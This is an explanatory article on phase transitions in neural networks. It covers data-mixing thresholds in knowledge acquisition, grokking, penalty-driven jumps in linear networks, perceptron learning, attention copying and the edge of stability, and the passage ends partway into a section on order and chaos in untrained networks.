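# Phase transitions in learning systems: how small changes to an algorithm can abruptly change what it does

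## What a phase transition is, and what the term means for learning systems

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the overall behaviour of a system as some setting passes a critical value, as when water turns to steam at 100 °C. Physicists developed the theory for matter, and since the 1990s researchers have applied it to neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, which learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. A slight change to a penalty, the make-up of the training data or the size of the network sometimes makes the trained system behave quite differently. Anyone who tests a system at one setting and relies on it at a nearby one needs to know when this happens.

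In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, on a mixture of web pages and short invented biographies. In one set of runs, the model had 410 million adjustable numbers, and biographies made up 20% of the training text. When the biographies described 720,000 people, the trained model correctly completed about 40% of sentences about a person's birth date, employer and so on. When they described 800,000 people, an increase of 11%, it completed about 1% correctly, compared with 0.44% for random guessing, so it had learned almost nothing about any of them.

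Their explanation is that a network of fixed size can store only so much, and training tends to use that capacity where it reduces prediction errors most. If the biographies' share of the text stays at 20%, adding people makes each person appear less often, so storing a fact about any one of them prevents fewer errors. Below a certain frequency, using the same capacity for web text reduces errors more. Because all the biographies appear equally often, they all fall below that frequency together. In the theory, the minimum share of biographies at which any are worth learning is proportional to S / M^(α+1), where S is the number of facts, M is the model's capacity, and α describes how fast errors on web text fall as models grow. Increasing the number of people from 720,000 to 800,000 raises that threshold by 11%, apparently from just under 20% to just over.

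### Water, magnets and the energy curve

The control parameter is the setting that physicists vary, such as temperature for a kettle. The order parameter is a quantity they measure to distinguish one phase from another. For water and steam it is density, and for an iron magnet it is magnetisation, the degree to which the tiny magnets of its atoms line up.

Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, sorts phase transitions by how the order parameter changes. At a first-order transition it jumps, as density does when water boils. At a continuous transition, also called second-order, it grows from zero without a jump, as magnetisation does when iron cools through its critical temperature. One substance can show both kinds. Thomas Andrews found in 1869 that the jump in carbon dioxide's density on boiling shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres. Above that temperature,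 the fluid goes from dense to thin without a phase transition. A smooth but fast change of this kind is a crossover, which can be hard to distinguish from a phase transition on a graph.

Lev Landau gave the standard account of how a smooth cause produces an abrupt effect in 1937. A system left alone settles where its free energy, a quantity that balances energy against disorder, is lowest. Near a transition one can write that energy as a function of the order parameter m:

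F(m) = a·m² + b·m⁴

Here b is positive, and a varies smoothly with the control parameter. For a magnet, a is positive when the iron is hot and negative when it is cold. The slope of the curve is 2a·m + 4b·m³, and the lowest points lie where the slope is zero. While a is positive, the slope is zero only at m = 0, the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve. Once a turns negative, m = 0 becomes the top of a hump between two valleys at m = ±√(−a/2b).

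When b = 1, the lowest point is at m = 0 for a = 0.02, m = 0.1 for a = −0.02, and m = 1 for a = −2. So the first 1% of the change in a from 0 to −2 moves the order parameter 10% of the way to its final value. The formula itself is smooth, but the change in m is abrupt because the system sits at the lowest point, and the position of that point has a kink at a = 0. Just before the change, the curve is almost flat around m = 0, so random disturbances move m more than usual, which is a warning sign of a continuous transition.

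A first-order transition needs a curve with competing valleys, for instance F(m) = a·m² − b·m⁴ + c·m⁶, with b and c positive. If b and c are both 1 and a is slowly lowered, a second valley appears away from zero at a = 1/3. At a = 1/4 this new valley, at m ≈ 0.7, is as deep as the one at zero, and for smaller a it is deeper. But a ridge separates the two, so a system resting at m = 0 stays there until a reaches 0, when its valley disappears and it drops to m ≈ 0.8. Between a = 1/4 and a = 0 the system is in a metastable state, which persists although a better state exists because a barrier lies between them. Very pure water that stays liquid below its freezing point is also metastable.

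When a rises again, the system stays in the outer valley until that valley vanishes at a = 1/3. Between 0 and 1/3, the system's state therefore depends on its history as well as on the value of a. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

### Why finite systems blur the edge

Strictly, no finite system has a sharp transition. Kadanoff argues this from the free energy, which statistical mechanics calculates by adding up one smooth term for every possible arrangement of the particles and taking the logarithm of the sum. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, so a jump or kink can arise only when the number of terms is infinite. His earlier article *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) states that phase transitions "are solely a property of infinite systems".

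This seems to conflict with the fact that a kettle holds a finite amount of water, which still boils. The philosophical study *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) presents the puzzle as a set of contradictory propositions, and treats denying that the transitions in real matter are literally singularities as a plausible solution. They are very slightly rounded. A cubic centimetre of air holds perhaps 10²⁰ particles, and in a system that large the rounding is too slight to see.

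For neural networks, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that shows how a transition sharpens as the system grows. The probability of finding the order parameter at m is proportional to exp(−Λ·s(m)), where s is an energy curve and Λ is a number that grows with the system. Suppose one valley in the curve is 0.01 deeper than another. With Λ = 100, the system is only 2.7 times as likely to be in the deeper valley. With Λ = 10,000, the odds are more than 10⁴³ to one. In a small system, the switch spreads over a range of settings in which both outcomes occur, and this range shrinks as the system grows. The number of weights can be a poor guide to Λ. The networks in the paper's experiments were 10,000 units wide, but Λ was only 750.

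### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. They start out random. A training program feeds in examples, the training data, and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

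Gradient descent repeats this step thousands or millions of times, and η is the learning rate. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. After training, the developer measures the network on test data, which are examples held back from training, because a network can fit the training examples without learning the rule behind them.

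Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. They include the learning rate, the batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Changing a hyperparameter affects behaviour only indirectly, which is why the effect can be out of proportion to the change.

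In the analogy with physics, the loss corresponds to energy and the noise of the batches to temperature. The analogy is imperfect because developers usually stop training long before the system reaches anything like equilibrium. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a review in which Yasaman Bahri and colleagues warn that this makes the term a metaphor in deep learning.

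Some small networks undergo phase transitions in the sense physicists use. Lavie and colleagues trained networks with one attention layer, the component of a language model that determines which other words the model uses, to copy the preceding symbol in a sequence. The control parameter was the number of training sequences, and they trained ten networks at each of 14 values from 1 to 800. The order parameter was the strength of the copying pattern inside the network. Whether copying appeared abruptly or gradually depended on the form of attention. With the standard form, it appeared abruptly near 300 sequences, where their theory had predicted a first-order transition. With a simplified "linear" form, the network went through a continuous transition by about 100 sequences, after which it attended to all positions equally, and then gradually began to copy through a crossover.

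### Three things that share the name

In machine learning the term covers changes across settings, changes during a single training run and changes with model size.

To study a change across settings, researchers fully train many networks, each with a different value of one setting, and compare the results. This is closest to the physicist's meaning of a phase transition, because each trained network is like a kettle left to settle at its own temperature. The biography experiment is an example of this kind of change.

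Some abrupt changes happen during a training run, while every setting stays fixed. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately produced such a shift in a network of 170 weights. Starting from random weights, the network found the best solution in about 10 epochs. When they repeated the run with the same settings but started from weights trained under a stronger penalty on large weights, the network stayed at a poorer solution for about 5,500 epochs and then left it abruptly.

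That is hysteresis, followed by escape from a metastable state. At epoch 5,500, the noise of gradient descent carried the network over the energy barrier, though no setting had passed a critical value and the energy curve had not changed. The waiting time grew exponentially as the experimenters lowered the learning rate, as the physics of such escapes predicts. It is unclear whether grokking in ordinary networks works this way, because here the experimenters created the metastable state themselves.

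Some authors use "phase" even more loosely, for a stage of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models that differ only in their seed and identifies four phases. The models' predictions are uniform at first, then converge sharply, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. The boundaries between these stages need not be critical points in any sense.

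To study how abilities change with model size, researchers train a family of networks of different sizes and look for the size at which an ability appears. Abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones are called emergent capabilities. For example, Gu and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on a fixed mixture and found that accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a threshold size, then rose quickly to above 60%. In physics, a transition becomes sharp only as the system's size goes to infinity. The analogy needs care when model size is itself the control parameter, because a researcher then needs some other measure of size to check for sharpening.

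An abrupt change between settings does not imply an abrupt change during training, or vice versa. Gu and colleagues found abrupt changes as they varied the share of biographies and the model size, so they tested whether longer training would produce one too. They held the share at 20%, where a 70-million-parameter model had learned nothing, and trained it sixteen times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy stayed near zero. Ersoy and Wiesner's network, by contrast, changed abruptly during training with no change in settings. A developer who watches one run improve smoothly therefore learns little about where a run with a slightly different setting would end up.

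### Four tests for a reported transition

Steep curves are common in machine learning, and many are called phase transitions on weak evidence. Four questions help distinguish phase transitions from other steep curves: how much the researchers changed the setting, what they measured, how wide the transition was, and whether it recurred across random seeds.

It is easy to overlook how much a setting changed between two points on a graph when a line joins them. The step from 720,000 to 800,000 people is small. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies for a 410-million-parameter model from 30% to 40%, and accuracy rose from near zero to 80%. But that increased the share by a third, and they tried only four values, so accuracy could rise suddenly or gradually between 30% and 40%.

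A strict score can make gradual improvement look like a jump. A birth date counts as correct only if the day, month and year are all right, so a model can improve steadily while its score stays at zero. Gu and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on the biographies, which reflects partial improvement, and still found the transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, goes further and says the order parameter should not be the metric that needs explaining. If only test accuracy changes, the transition may be an artifact of the benchmark. A change in some internal measure of the network is better evidence, especially if it comes before the change in accuracy.

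Width is the range of settings over which the system passes from one behaviour to the other. For 70-million-parameter models, Gu and colleagues report these averages over three seeds:

| Share of biographies in the training text | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
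| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

The onset is distinct, but the climb afterwards is gradual and is still under way when the share has nearly doubled. This looks more like a continuous transition than a jump.

The stronger form of the width test is to check whether the transition narrows as the system grows, since a crossover stays rounded at any size. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often claim a transition after fitting a curve to a single training run. They trained one network design to add numbers modulo a prime p (as a clock adds modulo 12) and used p as the system's size. The control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums used in training. The order parameter measured how much the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions.

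Across 13 primes, larger p gave a steeper change, always near a fraction of 0.4. The spread between seeds kept growing with p, whereas at a crossover it should level off, and a true transition fitted this growth clearly better. This is among the most careful evidence for a trained network, but the finer of the two sweeps covered less than a threefold range of p, and the study compared the transition with only one simple model of a crossover.

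The opening example's weakest point is that Gu and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds for the comparison of 720,000 with 800,000 people. Some of that contrast could therefore be luck, although the mixing-ratio results above were much the same with each seed. Averaging across runs can also mislead, because near a first-order transition in a finite system, runs should split into two groups, one in each valley, and the mean describes neither group. Bi and colleagues looked for such a split among 50 seeds per setting and found a single cluster, but another of their statistics pointed towards a first-order transition, so they leave its order open.

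The number of random seeds an experiment needs depends on how rare outlier runs are. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a collection of 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the runs trained similarly, but a few were outliers. If one run in ten is an outlier, an experiment with three seeds has a 73% chance of including none.

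## Transitions that can be calculated exactly

A few learning problems are simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The algebra shows why the solution that minimises the loss can jump as a setting changes, even though the equations are smooth.

### A product of weights under a penalty

The smallest example is a linear network trained to output the number 1. If the input is 1 and each layer multiplies by the same weight w, two layers output w² and three layers output w³. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty acts much like weight decay, because its slope is proportional to the weight. The control parameter is γ, and the order parameter is the output, which is the product of the weights.

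With two layers the loss is

(1 − w²)² + 2γw² = 1 − 2(1 − γ)w² + w⁴

Apart from the constant, this is Landau's curve a·m² + b·m⁴, with m = w, a = −2(1 − γ) and b = 1. Its lowest point is at w² = 1 − γ when γ is below 1, and at w = 0 for larger γ. As the penalty γ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. It stays at 0 after that, so the transition is continuous.

With three layers the loss is

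(1 − w³)² + 3γw² = 1 + 3γw² − 2w³ + w⁶

For small w, w² is far larger than w³ (0.01 against 0.001 when w = 0.1), so moving away from zero raises the loss at first, however small the penalty. The point w = 0 is therefore always the bottom of a valley. A second valley can exist further out. The slope of the loss is 6w(γ − w + w⁴), so the bottom of the outer valley satisfies γ = w − w⁴. Substituting this into the loss shows that the two valleys are equally deep when w³ = 1/2, which happens at γ ≈ 0.397. Just below that penalty, the best network outputs slightly more than 0.5, and just above it, the best network outputs 0.

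This is because the product of three small weights is tiny. Three weights of 0.1 produce an output of 0.001, so they increase the penalty more than they reduce the error. This reverses only if all three weights are fairly large, so the best solution jumps from zero to fairly large weights.

The lowest possible loss is continuous at the transition, where it equals 1. Just below the transition, 0.25 of the loss is squared error and 0.75 is penalty, while just above it, all of the loss is squared error. A graph of the total loss against γ would therefore show only a kink, even though the squared error quadruples.

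The same algebra works for any number of layers L. The output just before the jump is (L − 2)/(L − 1), so deeper networks have larger jumps, at smaller penalties:

| Layers | Penalty γ at the transition | Output just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no transition | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.89 |

Three weights can have a perfectly sharp transition, although a finite amount of water cannot, because the calculation includes no noise. It takes the exact lowest point of the curve, which corresponds to an infinite Λ in the formula exp(−Λ·s(m)). Any noise in training would make both outcomes possible near γ = 0.397 and blur the transition.

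The three-layer example also has hysteresis. If γ rises slowly, a network in the outer valley stays there past 0.397, until the valley disappears at γ ≈ 0.472. The output has fallen to 0.25 by then, and it now drops to zero. Lowering γ again does not restore the output, because the valley at zero persists at every positive γ.

### From one product to trained networks

In this example all the weights are equal and there is only one input. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that the pattern holds for linear networks of any width, even with random noise in their hidden units. They proved that a network with no hidden layers (layers between input and output) has no transition, a network with one (like the two-layer product) has a continuous transition, and a network with two or more has a first-order transition. In the limit of infinite depth, even the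 lowest loss jumps as soon as the penalty exceeds zero, which fits the trend in the table.

With one hidden layer, the transition happens when the penalty equals the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets, regardless of how many weights the network has. In the two-layer example that correlation is 1, so the transition is at γ = 1. For deeper networks, they proved that a jump exists but have no general formula for its position. When they trained linear networks, the transition happened at a penalty of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and about 0.15 with two.

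Practical networks apply a nonlinear function after each layer. The proof should extend to functions that are nearly straight around zero, such as tanh, and Ziyin and Ueda found both kinds of transition in networks that use tanh. The proof may not extend to ReLU, a widely used function with a kink at zero.

They also suggest avoiding the jump by raising the weights to a higher power in the penalty. In the three-layer example, this means penalising w⁴ instead of w². The cube then outweighs the penalty near zero, so zero is no longer a valley. In their experiments, this prevented the collapse to zero even at very high penalties, though zero remained a flat spot that training takes a long time to leave.

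*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extended the theory to linear networks with many inputs and outputs, which usually have more than one feature to learn. Here a feature is an independent pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, with strength η. If the patterns in the inputs line up with those in the outputs, and data are unlimited, the loss splits into a separate term for each feature. Each feature then has its own transition, which is continuous in networks with one hidden layer and first-order in deeper ones.

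In the three-layer example, replacing the target 1 with η moves the jump to γ ≈ 0.397·η^(4/3). Ladewig and colleagues use features with strengths η of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 as an illustration. These would vanish at penalties γ of about 0.37, 0.18 and 0.08, so as the penalty rises, the network abruptly loses one feature at a time, starting with the weakest.

Experiments with curved functions show similar cascades. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, trained small networks on random data with known correlations and raised the penalty in small steps, starting each network from the weights of the one before. The error rose smoothly to its maximum in networks with one hidden layer but jumped in networks with two. When the data had two outputs instead of one, a second transition appeared at both depths.

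They then repeated the experiment with two hidden layers, this time starting every network from fresh random weights. The collapse came at a lower penalty than before. Near the transition, some networks collapsed to zero while others with the same penalty still learned the task. This split is expected for a first-order transition.

Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, applied the method to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. As they raised the penalty, the error made five pronounced jumps, and at each one the network lost accuracy on particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave coinciding curves, and a learning rate ten times higher did not move the transitions. This is good evidence that the jumps are reproducible. But all the networks had two hidden layers of 128 units,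 so the experiment does not show whether the jumps sharpen as the network grows.

The paper explains the jumps by the curvature of the error. The penalty adds the same upward curvature everywhere. Where the error itself curves upwards, the sum of error and penalty has one valley, which moves smoothly as the penalty changes. Where the error curves downwards strongly enough, a ridge separates two valleys, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. This happens with the three-layer product because its error curves downwards for small positive w.

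### A student with weights of +1 or −1

The amount of training data can also be a control parameter. The classic example is the perceptron, the simplest neural network, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds them up and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs. Another, the student, has to learn the teacher's weights from those inputs and labels. In the version with a jump, every weight of both perceptrons is either +1 or −1.

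The order parameter is the overlap R, the average of each student weight times the corresponding teacher weight. R is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do. The probability that the student mislabels a new input is arccos(R)/π, which is 50% at R = 0 and zero at R = 1.

Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a calculation that Seung and colleagues published in 1992 for training with very strong noise. The student moves at random among all 2^N possible sets of weights, with a preference for those that make fewer errors on the training data. That preference pulls it towards the teacher. Sheer numbers pull it the other way, because vastly more sets of weights agree with the teacher on half the positions than on nearly all of them. The mixing entropy measures these numbers. It is the logarithm of how many students have overlap R, divided by N:

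s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R)·ln(1 + R) + (1 − R)·ln(1 − R)]

It falls from 0.69 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where the teacher's own weights are the only possibility. For large N, the student settles where the following free energy is lowest:

f(R) = α·arccos(R)/π − s(R)

Here α is the number of examples per weight divided by the strength of the noise, so ten times as much noise requires ten times as much data.

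Setting the slope of f to zero gives α = π·√(1 − R²)·artanh(R). As R goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of about 2.08 at R ≈ 0.83, then falls back to zero. So as long as α is below 2.08, f has a valley where the student is only partly right. Its error there is 39% at α = 1. There is always another valley at R = 1, where f is zero. The two valleys are equally deep at α ≈ 1.69. Beyond that point perfect agreement is the better state, so the equilibrium error drops from about 30% to zero.

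Perfect agreement is always a local minimum of f because a student with only a few wrong weights still makes many mistakes. If one weight in a thousand is wrong, R is 0.998 and the error is already 2%. At α = 1.69, this error raises the first term of f by 0.034, while the greater number of such students lowers f by only 0.008.

The ridge between the valleys makes the poor state metastable. At the transition, the ridge's height is about 0.055 per weight, and the number of weights corresponds to Λ. With 1,000 weights, the student is roughly 10²⁴ times less likely to be on the ridge than in the poor state's valley. In practice, a large student stays in the poor state until α is close to 2.08, where that valley disappears. By then its error has fallen to about 19%, and from there the error drops to zero.

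Without noise there is still a jump, at about 1.245 examples per weight. Scardecchia (2025) explains in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* that below this threshold the number of students that fit all the examples grows exponentially with N, while above it, in a typical problem, only the teacher fits them all. The threshold cannot be below 1 because each label is a yes-or-no answer, and determining N weights with two possible values each takes at least N such answers.

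*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gives nearly the same threshold, 1.249. It also considers a perceptron with continuous weights, whose lowest achievable error falls smoothly as data accumulate. So the jump depends on the weights having only two possible values, which leaves no student arbitrarily close to the teacher.

More data can also make a network fail abruptly. Kinzel describes the Hopfield model, a network of connected units that stores patterns and can recover one of them from a damaged copy. Without noise, it works well up to about 0.14 random patterns per unit. Beyond that, it settles into states that have nothing in common with any of the stored patterns.

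These results can be surprising because much of learning theory describes error by an upper limit that falls smoothly as data increase. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, point out that the error itself can jump even when its upper limit is smooth. Physicists can find these jumps because their methods describe the typical case instead of the worst one, but the methods require strong assumptions about the data.

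### Copying in an attention layer

The theory behind Lavie and colleagues' copying experiment applies this kind of analysis to attention and explains why copying appeared abruptly with standard (softmax) attention but gradually with linear attention.

An attention layer determines how much each position in a sequence takes from every position. The calculation gives the probability of each attention pattern in a network that has to fit a given number of sequences, by adding up all the ways the network's weights can produce that pattern. The symmetry of the task reduces the problem to two order parameters, the strength of pooling (attention spread equally over all positions) and the strength of copying (attention to the preceding position only). The energy curve for these two parameters has one term that favours small weights and another that favours accurate copying, and more data strengthens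 the second.

With linear attention, reversing the signs of both order parameters leaves the energy unchanged, because the next layer can reverse its signs too. Near zero, the energy curve therefore resembles Landau's curve for a magnet, and pooling grows continuously from zero once there are enough data. The formula gives a transition point of about 23 sequences, but the estimate from the experiments is near 100, so the formula is only a rough guide. Copying begins to take over at around 320 sequences. This later change is a gradual crossover, because pooling has already broken the symmetry.

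Softmax converts the network's raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If all the scores are zero, every position gets an equal share, so the network pools without having learned anything. Any share q that goes to copying has to come out of pooling, which leaves only one independent order parameter. To move a share q onto the preceding position in a sequence of L symbols, the network must raise that position's score above the others by

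ln[(1 + (L − 1)·q) / (1 − q)]

The penalty in the energy curve is proportional to the square of this gap. For sequences of 25 symbols, the squared gap is 0.5 at a share of 4%, 1.8 at 10% and 3.9 at 20%. The penalty curve therefore bends upwards at first, then rises roughly linearly. The gain in accuracy starts small, accelerates and then levels off. Together, the two curves produce one valley with almost no copying and another with strong copying. As in the three-layer product, a small amount of copying adds more to the penalty than it gains in accuracy. With more data the copying valley deepens, and near 300 sequences it becomes the lower of the two.

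The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with the task. With softmax, the number of sequences needed grows roughly as L·(ln L)², and with linear attention the number needed for copying grows as L^1.5 times the square root of the number of different symbols. Softmax therefore needs less data when sequences are long. In experiments that varied both the length and the number of symbols, the observed boundaries followed the formulas.

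They tested the theory with two training methods. To check the calculation itself, they used a sampler that adds random noise to every step, so that over a long enough run it visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability. They also used Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, to see whether ordinary training ends up where the theory predicts. With softmax, the two methods' points overlap on the graph, and every Adam run reached the lowest valley, so a first-order transition does not always trap a network in the worse state.

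The check on linear attention is weaker. The paper reports only the Adam runs that reached the lowest valley, so those results do not show how often training finds it. The sampler also deviated from the prediction near the crossover, where the energy curve is flat and fluctuations are large.

The theory covers a single very wide, strongly regularised attention layer, trained on data that give the correct symbol for every position. Copying is also only the first of two steps in an induction head, a component of real language models that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. It is an open question whether the second step changes the kind of transition.

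### When training misses the best solution

These calculations describe the best solution or the most typical one, but training may end up at a different one. In the three-layer product with γ = 0.1, the best network outputs 0.90 and has a loss of 0.29. It is separated from the solution at w = 0, where the loss is 1, by a ridge at w ≈ 0.1 that rises only 0.001 above that loss. Gradient descent finds the best solution if it starts at w = 0.11 but converges to zero if it starts at w = 0.09, even though the penalty is far below the critical value of 0.397.

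Ziyin and Ueda saw the same effect in a network with two hidden layers. They drew the initial weights at random around zero, with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01. Over a wide range of penalties, one initialisation led to a worse solution than the other. Larger initial weights made the network more likely to learn, and smaller ones made it more likely to collapse to zero.

Noise can carry a network over a ridge, but this may take thousands of epochs. Besides the 5,500-epoch wait in their grokking study, Ersoy and Wiesner report a run that started from the zero solution with two features to learn. The network took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one feature and more than 10,000 to learn both.

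These delays were much longer than the height of the ridge would suggest. The ridge was about 0.003 high along the easiest route, but the way the waiting time changed with the learning rate implied an effective height of about 0.15, fifty times as much. The paper attributes the difference to the many other directions in which noise can push the weights. An energy curve with one variable can therefore locate a transition correctly but greatly underestimate how long a network will stay on the wrong side of it.

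Above 1.245 examples per weight, the examples determine the teacher perceptron, but finding it could mean checking an exponentially large number of candidates. According to Scardecchia, at least four practical algorithms solve the problem, except between about 1.0 and 1.5 examples per weight. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* left open whether any efficient algorithm can learn perfectly just above the 1.245 threshold.

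A slightly larger network has a similar gap. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) analyses a network with two hidden units and weights of +1 or −1. Perfect generalisation is possible in principle from about 1.54 examples per weight, but the efficient algorithm in the study reaches it only at about 1.99. An estimate based only on the algorithm's results would therefore put the point where perfect generalisation becomes possible almost 30% too high.

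Algorithms can also find solutions that are better than the typical one. In the perceptron problem, most students that fit all the examples are isolated, meaning that changing a few weights spoils the fit. Practical algorithms usually find solutions in rare, dense clusters, and Scardecchia notes that these solutions make fewer errors on new inputs than the standard theory predicts. A calculation that counts all solutions equally describes the common, isolated ones, which these algorithms almost never find.

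One way to close the gap is to analyse the training process itself. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, 2026) does this for a problem in which each training example is a bag of many items and its label depends only on the highest-scoring item. A medical example would be a tissue sample whose diagnosis depends on a single patch. The program must learn which direction in the data determines the score without being told which item decided the label. Because gradient descent cannot work well with a strict maximum, the program uses a smoothed version that gives every item some weight.

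In the limit of large bags and many dimensions, they found a sharp boundary in the overlap between the program's starting direction and the true one. Above the boundary, the decisive item dominates the smoothed maximum, and gradient descent improves the direction. Below it, the other items outweigh the decisive one and the slope with respect to direction is zero, so the program adjusts other quantities, such as the overall scale, without improving the direction.

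For the settings used in the simulations, the formula gives a boundary at an initial overlap of about 0.29. In 150 dimensions, the larger of the two simulated sizes, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.08 with the true direction, so a random start is almost certain to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. In the 22-dimensional simulations, runs that started on opposite sides of the boundary behaved differently. In 150 dimensions, learning stalled, as the theory predicts for large systems. The equations are least accurate near the boundary, where the correction for finite size becomes very large.

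## Learning rate and initialisation: when training itself breaks down

Even when a good solution exists, gradient descent reaches it only if its steps are short enough and the initial weights are about the right size, and both conditions have thresholds.

Near a minimum, a smooth loss curve looks like a parabola, ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ measures how steeply the sides rise. The slope at x is λx, so one step with learning rate η changes x to

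x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)·x

Every step multiplies the error by the same factor, and the error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1. Training therefore converges only if η is below 2/λ, which is 0.2 for λ = 10. At η = 0.199 the factor is −0.99, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other and lands slightly closer to the minimum each time. After 1,000 steps the error is about 23,000 times smaller. At η = 0.201 the factor is −1.01, and after 1,000 steps the error is about 21,000 times larger.

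The contrast comes from repeating the update many times. After 10 steps the two errors still differ by only about 20%, so taking more steps sharpens this threshold, much as adding more particles sharpens a phase transition in matter.

A network has many weights, and its loss bends more in some directions than in others. The direction in which it bends most sets the limit on η, and researchers call λ in that direction the sharpness.

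### Why networks can train at the threshold

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness changes during training. If it stayed fixed, training would break down at a predictable learning rate. They used full-batch gradient descent, which processes all the training data at every step and so has no random noise. In one run, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 small photographs at η = 0.01, for which the threshold sharpness is 200.

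The sharpness rose during training until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, each swing larger than the last, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later the loss shot up. It soon came down and, despite many brief rises, kept falling over the long run, while the sharpness hovered around 200. The same pattern appeared with other network designs, tasks and learning rates. The researchers named this pattern the edge of stability.

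Training survives because the swings reduce the sharpness, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. In the loss ½·s·x², for example, x and s are both weights, and s is also the sharpness. The slope with respect to s is ½x², so each step with learning rate η lowers s by ½ηx², which is negligible until the swings in x become large. If η = 0.2, the threshold is 10. When training starts at s = 10.05 and x = 0.1, the swings grow to about 0.12, by which time s has dropped to 10. Then they shrink, and s settles at about 9.9. In a real network the sharpness tends to drift upwards again, and the cycle repeats.

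The cause of the upward drift is still unclear. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the drift happens only when training would settle at a higher sharpness than that of the initial weights.

The network's sharpness λ adjusts to the learning rate, so the threshold 2/λ is not fixed like the boiling point of water. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed this by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. A small change in the learning rate near the threshold therefore changes the sharpness of the solution slightly, and the run still succeeds.

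Developers could avoid the edge by using a very small learning rate, but training would be much slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate that stayed below the threshold and 1,000 with a larger one. In a standard image network trained with an extremely small learning rate, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

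Until recently, most of the evidence came from small image networks. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. From each checkpoint, they simulated further training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, at learning rates around the one in use. They first removed the directions in which the loss curves downwards, because the simulation would diverge along them at any learning rate. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

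Many checkpoints were at the edge in this sense, but the effect disappeared when batches were small or when the learning rate had dropped far enough late in training. Runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04 went well past the edge. Their estimated critical rate averaged a tenth of the rate in use, and they finished with a higher loss.

### Order and chaos in an untrained network

Repeated multiplication also happens inside a deep network, as a signal passes from layer to layer. Suppose two inputs are almost identical and each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.95. After 100 layers the difference is 0.006 times its original size, so the output hardly depends on the input. If each layer instead multiplies the difference by 1.05, it grows 131-fold, unless it first becomes as large as the signals themselves, and nearly identical inputs produce very different outputs. Researchers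 call the first case the ordered phase, the second the chaotic phase, and the boundary between them the edge of chaos.

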